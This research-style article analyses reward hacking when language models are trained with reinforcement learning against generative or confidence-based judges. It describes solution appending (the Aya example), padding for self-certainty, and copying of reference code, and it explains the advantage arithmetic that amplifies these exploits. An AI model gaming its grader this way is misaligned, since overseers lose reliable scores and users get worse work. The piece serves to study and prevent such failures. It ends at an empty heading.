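# How language models exploit rewards from generative judges during reinforcement learning: solution appending, step inflation and step reduction

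## How a judge's written verdict becomes a training signal

Reinforcement learning is one of the main methods for improving how language models reason. The model writes answers to a set of problems, a grader scores them, and a training algorithm makes the model more likely to write text like the answers that scored well. In mathematics the grader can be a short program that compares the final answer with an answer key, but many tasks have no answer key. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty graders, describes how this kind of training has spread from mathematics and code into medicine, science and open-ended writing, where a second language model often does the grading. When the second model grades an answer wrongly, the first model learns from the wrong score.

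Reward hacking occurs when a model raises its score without doing the task any better. If a grader favours long answers, for example, the model can score higher by padding its answers without getting more of them right. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a stricter definition, which distinguishes the true objective, which nobody can compute directly, from the proxy reward that training uses in its place. They define reward hacking as training that shifts a model towards outputs that raise the proxy and lower the true objective. They connect it to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

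*SPARK* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a paper on mathematical reasoning later renamed *ScalePRM*, provides some of the most detailed evidence of reward hacking against graders that write out their verdicts. Under one reward, the model learned to follow a failed answer with an unrelated problem that it could solve. Under others, it split its work into needless steps or packed a whole solution into a single step. In another training run, the same kind of grader worked well, largely because a program used a different method to turn the grader's text into a number.

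### The training loop

The policy is the model being trained, and the judge is the model that grades it. In each round, the policy samples several solutions to a problem. The judge reads the problem and each solution and writes an assessment, which a program converts into a number called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the policy so that solutions with higher rewards become more likely. This training is "online" because each round uses new text from the latest version of the policy.

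The judge usually doesn't change while the policy trains. It learned to grade from a fixed collection of solutions, and the policy's solutions drift further from that collection each round, towards whatever the judge scores highly. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that good predictions on one distribution of responses don't guarantee good predictions on the distribution that optimisation produces. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the training algorithm used in the ScalePRM study, includes a variant that keeps retraining the judge on the policy's recent outputs, mixed with 10% of older data. The ScalePRM study did not update its judges this way.

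*From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) used a small fine-tuned judge, which had done well on fixed test sets, to supply the reward for a training run in mathematics. At each checkpoint, the researchers sampled 1,000 training problems and had GPT-4o, a much larger model, grade the policy's responses as well. The two judges' grades stayed close for about 450 iterations, then diverged. GPT-4o's grades later fell steeply, and the training collapsed. No such divergence appeared with an untrained judge or a rule-based checker, so the fine-tuned judge's good test scores had not predicted its failure in training.

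*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with a simpler reward, based on the judge answering Yes to questions about a solution. When training continued far beyond the point where accuracy had levelled off, accuracy dropped sharply while the reward kept rising. Inspection showed that the reasoning had become formulaic and detached from the task. A rising reward is therefore weak evidence of learning. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends checking the policy with independent tests as well as the judge that trained it.

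It is less clear how much worse a judge gets during training. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, a judge without reference answers went from rejecting 68% of wrong solutions to rejecting 17% as the model writing them grew stronger, presumably because stronger models make more convincing mistakes. But that study compared different models, and almost all published error rates for judges come from fixed sets of outputs. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured, during reinforcement learning, how far such rates understate the errors a policy can exploit.

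### Outcome and process, scores and text

A judge can grade a whole answer at once, as an outcome reward model (ORM) does, or grade each step, as a process reward model (PRM) does. In *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) explain that grading each step is appealing because a single grade at the end of a long chain of reasoning is too coarse to locate an intermediate error.

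A single grade can also reward bad reasoning. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts with doctoral-level mathematics checked model-written solutions step by step. An answer key would have accepted every solution with the right final answer, but 3.5% of those solutions contained a wrong step on a grade-school problem set, and 51.8% did on Omni-MATH, a set of Olympiad-level problems.

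Classifiers and generative judges also differ in what they produce. A classifier returns a number between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that a solution or a step is right. A generative judge writes text that includes its verdict. *Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example that shows why one might prefer a generative judge. A man cancels a $60 cable package and subscribes to one streaming service for $10 and two more at $10 each, with 20% off those two. The solution under review charged him for only one of the two discounted services, so it gave his saving as $42 instead of $34. A classifier scored the solution 0.999. The generative judge went through it line by line, marked the third step incorrect, wrote that the two discounted services should cost $16, and ended with the verdict "No".

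A generative judge's answer has to be converted into a number to serve as a reward. Zhang and colleagues use the probability that the judge assigns to the word Yes, averaged over 32 separately sampled rationales. For the cable problem, this average was 0.0015. The ScalePRM study uses a cruder method, counting a written Yes as 1 and a written No as 0. Under this method the policy gains only when the verdict changes from No to Yes, whereas a probability rewards every small increase in the judge's confidence.

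Zhang and colleagues mostly used their judge to pick the best of several candidate solutions, which raised the share of grade-school problems solved from 73% to 93.4%. A mistaken Yes affects only one answer in this setup, because the model generating the solutions does not change, whereas in training it makes the model more likely to produce similar text. Judging in text may also add a weakness, since Gupta and Joshi cite tests in which simple patterns fooled generative judges in up to 77.9% of cases while classifiers resisted them. They also list process reward models that policies later exploited, so scoring individual steps does not by itself prevent exploitation.

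### From rewards to advantages

The training algorithm does not use the reward directly. It uses an advantage, a number that sets how strongly to make a piece of text more or less likely. The older standard method, proximal policy optimisation, computes advantages with the help of a second trained network, typically about as large as the policy, that predicts the reward to expect. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, does without that network. It samples a group of solutions to the same problem and compares each with the rest:

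Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of solution i, and mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. Four small groups show what the formula does.

| Rewards in the group | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 | 0.45 | 0.05 | +1, +1, −1, −1 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
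| 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

Only differences in reward within the group affect training. Subtracting the mean removes whatever the rewards have in common, and dividing by the standard deviation removes their scale, so a gap of 0.1 between rewards can change the policy as much as a gap of 1. If a reward adds several components together and the largest is the same for every solution in a group, a minor one determines which solutions training favours.

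The group with a single 1 could come from a hard problem on which all four solutions are wrong and the judge mistakenly approves one. That solution gets an advantage of 1.73, more than a correct solution gets when half the group is correct. In a group of 16, the only solution approved by mistake would get an advantage of nearly 4. GRPO therefore reinforces each wrongly approved solution most strongly when the problem is hard and such approvals are rare.

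When every solution in a group earns the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group, and implementations add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. *DAPO* (2025) discards such groups as wasted computation and samples more problems until the batch is full. These groups also matter for reward hacking, because when the judge mistakenly gives every solution a Yes, the reward does not push the model back towards solving problems honestly.

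The group comparison also explains why some of a judge's mistakes do little damage. Suppose a judge approves wrong solutions with probability p and rejects right ones with probability q, whatever the solutions look like. A wrong solution then earns p on average and a right one earns 1 − q. Subtracting the group mean leaves only the difference between them, 1 − p − q, as the signal. With p = 0.2 and q = 0.1, the signal shrinks to 0.7 of its full size but still favors right solutions. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Qwen2.5-7B, a model from Alibaba, reached 72.02% on a mathematics test after training with the rewards for 40% of the questions flipped, compared with 75.85% after training with clean rewards. However, a Llama model of similar size collapsed with 30% flipped.

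A judge's mistakes are far more dangerous when they depend on some feature of the text, because the policy can learn to produce that feature. In a controlled arithmetic experiment from the same review, a grader built to wrongly approve responses with the trigger "python" left the policy with a final accuracy of 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound grader. When a trigger worked only half the time, the policy did not exploit it. A judge's overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to this risk, which depends on whether the policy can find a trigger and how reliably the trigger works.

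In basic GRPO, every token (a word or piece of a word) in a solution receives the same advantage. The loss averages over the tokens of each response and then over the group, so each token in a long response has less weight. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a process version, which gives a reward at the end of each step and sets a token's advantage to the sum of the normalised rewards from that point on. The objective in the ScalePRM study uses the per-response average, but the study was run on verl, an open-source training library. According to *PrAg-PO* (2026), such libraries widely use a single average over all tokens in the group instead, so the code may have weighted long responses differently from the written formula.

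### The ScalePRM testbed

Rahman and colleagues wanted judges that needed no answer key at any stage. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct write eight solutions to each of 8,000 mathematics problems. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, then checked every solution 16 times without a reference answer, marking each step correct or incorrect. The majority mark across the 16 checks became the verdict on each step. For each solution, the researchers randomly picked one check that matched the majority on every step as the training example. After filtering, they had about 63,000 examples.

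They used these to fine-tune Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct into three generative judges. The ORM writes only a final verdict, Yes or No. The PRM marks each step before writing the verdict. PRM-CoT (for "chain of thought") does the same but writes a rationale before each mark.

The two process judges were tested on ProcessBench, a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the earliest wrong step or found no error. A judge is correct on a solution if it picks the same step as the experts, or accepts every step when they found no error. The score is an F1, here the harmonic mean of the judge's accuracy on solutions with an error and its accuracy on solutions without one.

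F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two. A judge that approved everything would have a = 0 and b = 100%, so its F1 would be 0, although its ordinary average would be 50%. F1 is therefore low both for a judge that always finds fault and for one that never does.

PRM had an F1 of 67.5 and PRM-CoT 65.7, averaged over four sets of problems. GPT-4o scored 61.9 as a judge on the same benchmark. When Rahman and colleagues gave the checking model the right answers while it prepared the training examples, the resulting judges scored slightly lower, at 66.4 and 63.2. The judges were good for their size at the time but still often wrong. A judge with equal accuracies and an F1 of 67.5 fails about one case in three, though finding the first error is harder than giving the right verdict.

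The policy was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model that follows instructions poorly before fine-tuning. Rahman and colleagues first fine-tuned it on 113,000 solutions written by a larger model, with each step in one pair of tags and the answer in another. The judge uses the tags to tell the steps apart, but the policy writes them, so it determines how many steps a solution appears to have.

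Reinforcement learning then used another 17,000 problems, with 16 sampled solutions per problem and a limit of 2,048 tokens per response. The penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from a reference model's, had a coefficient of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath*. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but a penalty this small leaves the policy plenty of room to produce unusual text.

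In the version that worked, the reward for a response that passed a format check was the judge's verdict y, equal to 1 for Yes and 0 for No. The judge wrote the step marks before reaching its verdict, so they could influence the verdict, but they were not part of the reward formula. The accuracies below are percentages for one answer per problem.

| | Fine-tuned start | Ground-truth reward | PRM verdict | PRM-CoT verdict |
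|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 79.0 | 83.7 | 82.8 | 85.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 3.3 | 26.7 | 26.7 | 30.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 20.0 |
| AMC 2023 | 52.5 | 59.1 | 62.5 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench | 34.7 | 40.0 | 38.7 | 42.7 |
| MinervaMath | 34.2 | 37.5 | 37.1 | 40.1 |
| Average | 34.5 | 43.9 | 44.1 | 47.4 |

The ground-truth reward, often called RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards), is 1 when the final answer matches the known one. PRM-CoT beat it on all six benchmarks without using any known answers. Some of the margins are small, and because each AIME set has only 30 problems, a 3.3-point difference there is a single problem. But PRM-CoT still leads when Rahman and colleagues sample 16 answers to each problem and average the results, with a mean of about 45% over the six benchmarks, compared with 41% for the ground-truth reward. PRM drops to about 40% by that measure,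 so its apparent tie with the ground-truth reward is less certain.

PRM scored 1.8 F1 points higher than the other judge on ProcessBench but was the worse reward. Although the gap is small, the reversal is a reason not to choose a judge for training by its benchmark score alone.

Two control runs make it less likely that the training procedure alone caused the improvement. Accuracy on three of the benchmarks stayed at its starting level of 29.67% when the reward was a coin flip. Rewarding agreement among the policy's own 16 answers kept pace with the ground-truth run at first, but training collapsed after 150 steps, when the policy had learned to give identical wrong answers.

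PRM-CoT's verdict was therefore a usable reward for this policy on these problems when a format check was applied first. The exploits arose in the same testbed when Rahman and colleagues left out the format check or used the step marks to calculate the reward, so they are evidence against those reward designs more than against generative judges in general.

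## Solution appending: a solved problem added after a wrong answer

Solution appending means following a failed answer with an unrelated, correctly solved problem, so that the judge approves the response as a whole. Rahman and colleagues observed it when they used the judge's verdict as the entire reward, with no format check. Any response that got a Yes received the full reward, whatever its format. They did one run with each of their three judges, and all three collapsed. In *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) had already seen a policy append solved problems when the reward was a model's confidence in the text.

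With PRM or PRM-CoT as the judge, the training reward reached 1.0 within 50 to 100 policy updates, meaning the judge was approving practically every response. Accuracy on MATH-500 then fell from about 79% at the start to near zero, and accuracy on the two AIME sets fell the same way. The ORM run progressed smoothly until about update 400, then collapsed suddenly.

Each update used a batch of 256, with 16 solutions per problem. If the batch size refers to problems, each update used 4,096 responses, and one pass through the 17,000 training problems took about 66 updates. On that assumption, the runs with the two process judges failed within the first one and a half passes, and the ORM run failed after about six.

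The same judges did not cause a collapse when the format check was on. On the three tests that Rahman and colleagues tracked during training (MATH-500 and the two AIME sets), the policy's average score rose from 29.67% to 41.13% with PRM-CoT, 34.0% with the PRM and 33.53% with the ORM.

### The Aya response

The published response from the unchecked runs answers a problem from the AIME, a US school mathematics competition. Every morning Aya walks 9 kilometres and spends t minutes in a coffee shop. The outing, including the coffee stop, takes 4 hours if she walks at s kilometres per hour and 2 hours and 24 minutes at s + 2 kilometres per hour. The task is to find how many minutes it takes at s + ½ kilometres per hour.

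Working in hours, the two cases give

9/s + t/60 = 4

9/(s + 2) + t/60 = 2.4

Subtracting the second equation from the first removes t and leaves 9/s − 9/(s + 2) = 1.6, whose positive solution is s = 2.5. At that speed the walk takes 3.6 hours, so the coffee takes the remaining 24 minutes. At 3 kilometres per hour the walk takes 3 hours, so the whole outing takes 204 minutes. Po-Shen Loh's *2024 AIME I Problem 1* gives the same answer.

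The policy set up both equations, subtracted them and correctly found s = 2.5. It then put 2.5 in the answer tags, but this is Aya's speed, and the problem asks for a time. After the closing tag, it wrote a new exercise, which was to multiply the scalar −½ by the matrix (−1 10). It gave (½ −5) as the final answer, went through the same exercise again, and received a reward of 1.0.

GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, so it reinforces a successful passage together with the failed attempt at the start and whatever follows the passage. The second copy is therefore not evidence that repetition helped.

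The habit's origin is uncertain, but it was probably pretraining on textbooks and web pages that print one exercise after another. A model trained on many such pages may occasionally start a new exercise when it finishes an old one. The solutions on which Rahman and colleagues had fine-tuned the policy are a less likely source, because they have step tags and the exercise does not. The problem comes from AIME 2024, one of the test sets, which suggests that the habit carried over to problems outside the training data.

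The size of the drop in accuracy is harder to explain, because the policy had been solving most MATH-500 problems and could have kept solving them before appending exercises. Part of the drop may come from the scoring. Programs that check mathematical answers often read only the last boxed expression in a response. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) used a checker like this to monitor their training runs in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*. If Rahman and colleagues scored their tests the same way, they would have marked a correct solution wrong whenever an unrelated exercise followed it. The policy may also have lost skill, because once an appended exercise secures the reward, the attempt before it can get worse without reducing that reward.

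### Which answer the verdict refers to

All three judges receive the problem and the whole response as one text and are asked whether "the answer" is correct. In an ordinary response, that phrase can refer to only one answer. The Aya response contains two, 2.5 and the matrix, and the prompt doesn't specify that the judge should assess the first.

The judges' training may have led them to focus on the added exercise. Rahman and colleagues generated solutions for the judges to learn from, using a prompt that asked for the answer on the last line. A judge trained on such solutions could easily learn to look for the answer at the end, where the policy puts the exercise. The exercise's arithmetic is right, so a judge that checks it has good reason to write Yes, which the program turns into a reward of 1.

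Rahman and colleagues observed rewards close to 1, accuracy close to zero, and responses that ended with solved exercises. To explain this, they propose that the judge evaluates the appended problem instead of the real one, but they report no experiment on the judge that would confirm it. One such experiment would be to delete the exercise from a few hundred approved responses and count how many verdicts change to No. Others would be to put a mistake in the exercise or move it before the real attempt. PRM-CoT's rationales would also show which problem it was checking, but the published example doesn't include any.

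The Aya response doesn't show why the judge wrote Yes, because the policy's work is correct up to the point where it stops. The judge could have found every step correct, missed that 2.5 is a speed, and written Yes even without the added exercise. That oversight is unlikely to explain a reward of 1.0 across thousands of problems. Two other explanations are harder to rule out. The judge may grade the response as a whole by how much correct work it contains, or it may tend to write Yes when a response looks unlike anything in its training data.

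*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) offers some indirect support for the proposed explanation. It tested reward models that output scores without writing any text, by removing or altering parts of the input and measuring how much the score changed. Deleting the problem statement changed the score relatively little. Deleting the second half of the solution often changed it more than deleting the first half. When a reward model chose the best of 16 solutions, average accuracy over four benchmarks was 66.5% with the problem statement and 66.1% without it.

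If the judges in the appending runs also pay little attention to the problem and a lot to the end of the solution, appending is a natural way to exploit them. However, Xu and colleagues found that pairing a solution with the wrong problem moderately affected its score, so their models did not ignore whether the two matched. The appended exercise may still satisfy a judge that checks for this match, because it includes its own problem statement, which is consistent with the working that follows.

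### Written rationales and the slower ORM collapse

PRM-CoT was the best of the three judges when the format check was on, but without the check it failed as quickly as PRM, even though it writes rationales. Nobody has established why, but a rationale mainly helps a judge detect wrong steps, and the steps in the appended exercise are correct but answer a different question. The solutions in the judges' training data all came from a model attempting the problem it was given, so PRM-CoT had probably seen few or no cases in which correct work should get a No for being irrelevant.

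Marking steps might even have made the process judges easier to mislead. They mark the steps before giving a verdict, and Rahman and colleagues suggest that the verdict sums up those marks. If the last few marks are all "correct", a Yes becomes more likely. The ORM writes no marks, so the exercise cannot influence its verdict this way. However, the exercise in the Aya response has no step tags, so the process judges may not have marked it.

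This would fit with *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which found that verifiers which classify an answer directly are substantially more robust than generative ones, both on fixed tests and during reinforcement learning. The ORM is a generative model, but it outputs a single word, so it works much like a classifier. The comparison is loose because the ORM isn't given a reference answer.

A study by Lyu and colleagues may help explain the delay. They trained a small policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, against seven judges, most of which sometimes accepted worthless responses such as a lone bracket or the words "Thought process:". The policy rarely produced such responses on its own, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at controlled rates. They defined a response pattern's exposure as how often the policy produced it multiplied by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the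 main runs in which exploitation occurred, the policy first exploited the pattern with the highest exposure. That was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those runs. The time until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

The three runs without a format check presumably began from the same fine-tuned policy, so appending would have been equally common at the start of each. If the same relation held, a delay four to eight times as long would mean the ORM initially accepted appended responses about a quarter to an eighth as often as the process judges did. This is a guess based on results from a much smaller model and different exploits, but it could easily be checked by showing all three judges the same appended responses.

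If each curve comes from a single run, the policy may simply have found the exploit later with the ORM by chance. The ORM run may also have collapsed for a different reason. Rahman and colleagues say that the training reward saturated at 1.0 with PRM and PRM-CoT, but they describe the ORM's failure only as a sudden collapse and do not say which judge approved the Aya response.

### One approved response in sixteen

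A rare behavior can quickly become dominant because of how GRPO calculates advantages. Suppose a problem is too hard for the policy and all 16 sampled solutions are wrong, but one of them ends with a solved exercise and gets a Yes from the judge. The rewards are one 1 and fifteen 0s, with a mean of 1/16, or 0.0625, and a standard deviation of √(1/16 × 15/16), or about 0.242.

Advantage of the appended response = (1 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ 3.87

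Advantage of each other response = (0 − 0.0625) / 0.242 ≈ −0.26

Some implementations, including that of Lyu and colleagues, use the sample standard deviation, which divides the sum of squared differences by 15 instead of 16. The two values would then be 3.75 and −0.25.

More generally, if k of the 16 responses get a Yes, each of those has an advantage of √((16 − k)/k) and each of the rest has −√(k/(16 − k)). The table follows one hard problem as appending spreads, assuming the judge approves every response with an appended exercise and rejects all others.

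| Responses with an appended exercise | Advantage of each | Advantage of each response without one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 8 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 12 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 15 | +0.26 | −3.87 |
| 16 | 0 | (none left) |

At first, when only one of the 16 responses appends a solved problem, training strongly reinforces it. Once 15 do, training discourages the remaining response just as strongly, even though it is an ordinary failed attempt and no worse than the others. When all 16 append, the advantages are zero, and only the KL penalty, which was very small in these runs, still pulls the policy back towards its earlier behaviour.

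A correct solution that stood alone among 15 failures would get the same 3.87. But learning to solve one hard problem helps with that problem and perhaps some similar ones, while the model can append the same matrix exercise to its answer to any problem in the training set. Updates from hundreds of unrelated problems can all reinforce that short passage.

Easy problems reinforce appending much less. If 8 of 16 responses are correct and one of the wrong ones gets a Yes by appending, nine responses have a reward of 1 and each gets an advantage of √(7/9), or about 0.88. If the other 15 are all correct, the appended response gets an advantage of zero, because every reward in the group is the same. It is not penalised either, so easy problems do little to discourage the appending that the policy learns on hard ones.

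Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of difficulty by training on two sets of problems, one that the starting policy solved about 17% of the time and one that it solved about 76% of the time. They ran 12 matched pairs of runs that differed only in the problem set. In 7 pairs, the policy exploited the judge on the hard problems but not on the easy ones, and the reverse never happened. Early in training with the exploitable judges, an approved response in a group of eight had an advantage of 1.7 to 2.0 on hard problems and 0.7 to 0.8 on easy ones. The two sets also differed in their mix of sources, so difficulty may not be the only cause.

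*Kevin* (2025), a project that trained models to write fast code for graphics processors, had the same problem. Its smaller models often copied the reference implementation they were meant to improve on. When a model couldn't write a working program, these copies were likely to be the only responses with a positive reward, and normalising the advantages reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger starting model, QwQ-32B, so that genuine attempts would succeed more often. Some of its responses still avoided the difficult part of the task.

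The policy may have learned to append solved problems even if it rarely did so at the start. In the runs by Lyu and colleagues, a pattern became established after the judge had approved it 234 to 804 times. At 4,096 responses per update, reaching that many approvals in 50 to 100 updates would take roughly 2 to 16 approvals per update, or 0.06% to 0.4% of responses. This is at best a rough guide because the two set-ups differ so much, but it suggests that a pattern could be too rare to notice in a sample of a hundred responses and still come to dominate the run.

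### When appending pays

Appending a solved problem increased the reward in the runs without a format check because no rule fixed where the answer ended. This is the only condition for the exploit that Rahman and colleagues tested directly. Their format check gave a reward of zero to any response with text after the answer, a second answer tag or a second boxed expression, and the runs with the check did not collapse. Since they added all three rules together, the comparison doesn't show which mattered most.

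The judge also saw the whole response. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, by contrast, a program extracted the last boxed answer and passed only that to the judge, or the last 1,000 characters if there was no box. With the Aya response, such a program would pass on only the matrix (½ −5) as the proposed number of minutes, and a judge would have little reason to accept it without the working that made it look correct.

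A third condition was that the judge had no known answer to compare against. Under the ground-truth reward, a program compares the policy's final answer with 204, and neither 2.5 nor the matrix matches. Giving a reference answer to a language-model judge protects less well. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) describes a training run in which the judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, had a reference solution, but the policy still collapsed into writing short openers such as "Solution", which contained no answer, and the judge consistently rewarded them. Solution appending differs from that exploit because it gives the judge real mathematics to approve.

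Finally, the policy needed an exercise it could reliably solve, since a judge that checks the appended work would presumably reject a wrong solution. The matrix exercise takes two multiplications and fits easily within the length limit. The policy could also reuse the same exercise for every problem, because the judge graded each response separately and so could not detect the repetition.

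## The same trick against a frozen confidence score

Policies have also learned to append solved problems when the reward involved no verdict. Zhao and colleagues reported this in May 2025, about half a year before the ScalePRM study, while testing a training method called Intuitor. Its only reward measures how confident a language model is in the text of a response. The idea is that models tend to be less confident on unfamiliar problems, so confidence might stand in for correctness when there is no answer key.

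In Intuitor, the policy itself supplies the confidence score, so the scorer changes with every update. The appending appeared in a comparison run where a frozen copy of the starting model did the scoring instead.

### How self-certainty works

Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Self-certainty measures how far these probabilities are from being equal, and averages the result over the response:

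self-certainty(o | q) = (1/|o|) · Σᵢ KL(U ‖ pᵢ)

KL(U ‖ pᵢ) = −(1/|V|) · Σⱼ log(|V| · pᵢ(j))

Here q is the problem, o is the response, |o| is its length in tokens and |V| is the vocabulary size. U gives every token the same probability, and pᵢ(j) is the model's probability for token j at position i. With a vocabulary of four tokens, equal probabilities score 0. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 score 0.43, and 0.97, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01 score 2.08.

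The formula gives a response a high score if, at each position, the text so far leaves little doubt about what comes next, regardless of whether the text is true or answers the question. Intuitor uses this score in place of the usual reward in GRPO's advantage formula. Two responses almost never have the same score, so nearly every group produces nonzero advantages, whereas a group with 16 identical verdicts produces none.

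The reward helps at first. Training with it on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set raised Qwen2.5-3B's score on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%, compared with 63.6% after training with the ground-truth reward. *No Free Lunch* (2025) also found early gains from internal rewards of this kind for base models, but little improvement for models already fine-tuned to follow instructions.

### Frozen and updated scorers

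To compare the frozen scorer with an updated one, Zhao and colleagues cut the batch from 896 responses per update to 224. Around update 100, the policy with the frozen scorer began adding an already solved problem to its answers. Its responses suddenly became much longer, and validation accuracy collapsed. With the updated scorer, training stayed stable and the exploit did not appear.

The likely reason is that self-certainty is an average. Suppose an attempt at a hard problem has 300 tokens with an average confidence of 15, and the policy adds 300 tokens of an easy exercise with an average of 25:

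(300 × 15 + 300 × 25) / 600 = 20

The score rises from 15 to 20 although the attempt is no better. With 900 easy tokens, it would be 22.5. These numbers are illustrative, and confirming the explanation would require measuring the attempt and the added problem separately. But a solved exercise makes good padding because its working is routine and the next token is usually easy to predict.

Zhao and colleagues tried two other rewards, and the results support this explanation. The first reward was the sum of the log-probabilities of the tokens in a response. Each term is zero or negative, so every extra token tends to lower the sum, and responses quickly became shorter. The second divided that sum by the response's length. The policy raised this reward by writing longer responses, and training became unstable. The two runs used models of different sizes, so the comparison is imperfect, but the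 opposite changes in length are what we would expect from the formulas.

A generative judge probably fails for a different reason. In the ScalePRM appending runs, the best available explanation is that the judge assessed the added exercise instead of the real problem. One exercise is enough to change the verdict from No to Yes, and adding more text doesn't raise the reward further. An averaged confidence score can be inflated without this mistake, because each easy token raises it a little more, up to the length limit.

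An experiment could distinguish the two explanations. A mistake in the added exercise should often make the judge reject the response, but it would barely change the average confidence if the text remained predictable. As a remedy, telling the judge exactly which answer to grade might stop it from approving appended exercises, but this would not help with a confidence score. Scoring only the text before the answer would remove the benefit of appending in both cases, but the policy could still raise its average confidence by padding the solution itself.

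Padding raises the score less when the scorer is updated, because training makes the policy more confident in its ordinary solutions. If the average confidence of the attempt in the example rises from 15 to 24, adding the same 300 easy tokens lifts it only to 24.5. But under GRPO, even that half-point gain can produce a large advantage when the other responses have similar scores.

### Collapse with an updated scorer

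Some evidence suggests that updating the scorer is enough. With Qwen2.5-3B, Intuitor stayed near its peak accuracy over two passes through the training problems. The trained policy's confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than the confidence of a policy trained with the ground-truth reward.

But Zhao and colleagues also describe a failure with the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Under their original settings, this model solved the given problem and then went on to an unrelated one, even before training. The habit grew stronger during training, even though Intuitor updates its scorer. They stabilised training by simplifying the system prompt, cutting the learning rate from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁶ and sampling 16 responses per problem instead of seven. They made all three changes together, so it is unclear which one helped. The failure supports the idea that appending starts as a habit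 from pretraining, which the reward then strengthens.

Other groups had less success with Intuitor. In the ScalePRM study, the training reward rose steadily while accuracy collapsed after 150 updates, and the policy gave confidently wrong answers. The accuracy measure counted a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts was right, so the collapse means the policy had largely stopped producing correct answers. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026), which has the same first author, found that self-certainty led to collapse in every setting tested. Even Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a model specialised in mathematics, collapsed after about 200 updates on mathematics problems.

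Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed analysis in *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*. They trained Qwen3-1.7B with Intuitor on the MATH problems. Between updates 30 and 80, average self-certainty rose from 55.03 to 61.54, while validation accuracy fell from 73.43% to zero. The drop was smaller in another of their comparisons, where accuracy with Intuitor fell from 69.7% at its best to 62.7% at the end.

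To explain why accuracy can rise before it falls, Lu and colleagues constructed a policy that writes two tokens. The first token selects one of three branches, only one of which is correct. The second adds 0 points to the response's confidence on one wrong branch, 1 on the correct branch and 2 on the other wrong branch. In the table, θ is the policy's only parameter, which increases during training. The percentages follow from their formula.

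| θ | Unsure, wrong | Correct | Confident, wrong | Average points added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 19% | 1% | 0.21 |
| 1 | 58% | 37% | 5% | 0.48 |
| 2 | 29% | 51% | 20% | 0.91 |
| 3 | 9% | 44% | 47% | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 11% | 88% | 1.88 |

At first, training mostly replaces low-confidence wrong answers with correct ones. Later it replaces correct answers with a kind of response that was rare at the start but has the highest confidence. This could be an attempt followed by an easy exercise. The example leaves out the KL penalty and proves only that accuracy can rise and then fall in this way, not that this explains any particular run.

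Padding can also occur inside the solution. Lu and colleagues asked two versions of an Intuitor policy to add up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284 itself), then do the same with the result. The first sum is 220 and the second, which is the correct answer, is 284. An early version got this right in 2,691 tokens. The final version worked out that 284 / 2 = 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It rechecked the list repeatedly without adding 142, and got 78 for the first sum. Its response was 3,641 tokens long and had an average self-certainty of 101.60, compared with 93.74 for the early version's response.

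This is only one example, and if each version of the model scored its own response, part of the increase may come from the model becoming more confident rather than from the repeated checks. Still, it shows that a long, repetitive response can have high confidence and a wrong answer even when it contains no unrelated exercise. A rule against text after the answer wouldn't catch such a response.

Simple changes to the reward did not prevent the collapse. When Lu and colleagues gave a reward of 1 to the two most confident responses in each group of eight and 0 to the rest, accuracy peaked at 75.89% and ended at 6.14%. Randomly discarding 40% of the responses left final accuracy at 15.14%. Their own method, which did better, sorts the tokens of each response by confidence and takes ten windows across the ranking. One response beats another if its average confidence is higher in at least eight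 windows, and it earns a reward if it beats three-quarters of the others. In the comparison where Intuitor fell to 62.7%, this method finished at 72.7%, close to its best of 73.4%.

It may still be vulnerable to appending. Adding easy tokens to the top of the ranking shifts every window except the last towards more confident tokens, so a padded response could beat an otherwise identical one in nine of the ten windows.

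### Rewarding agreement

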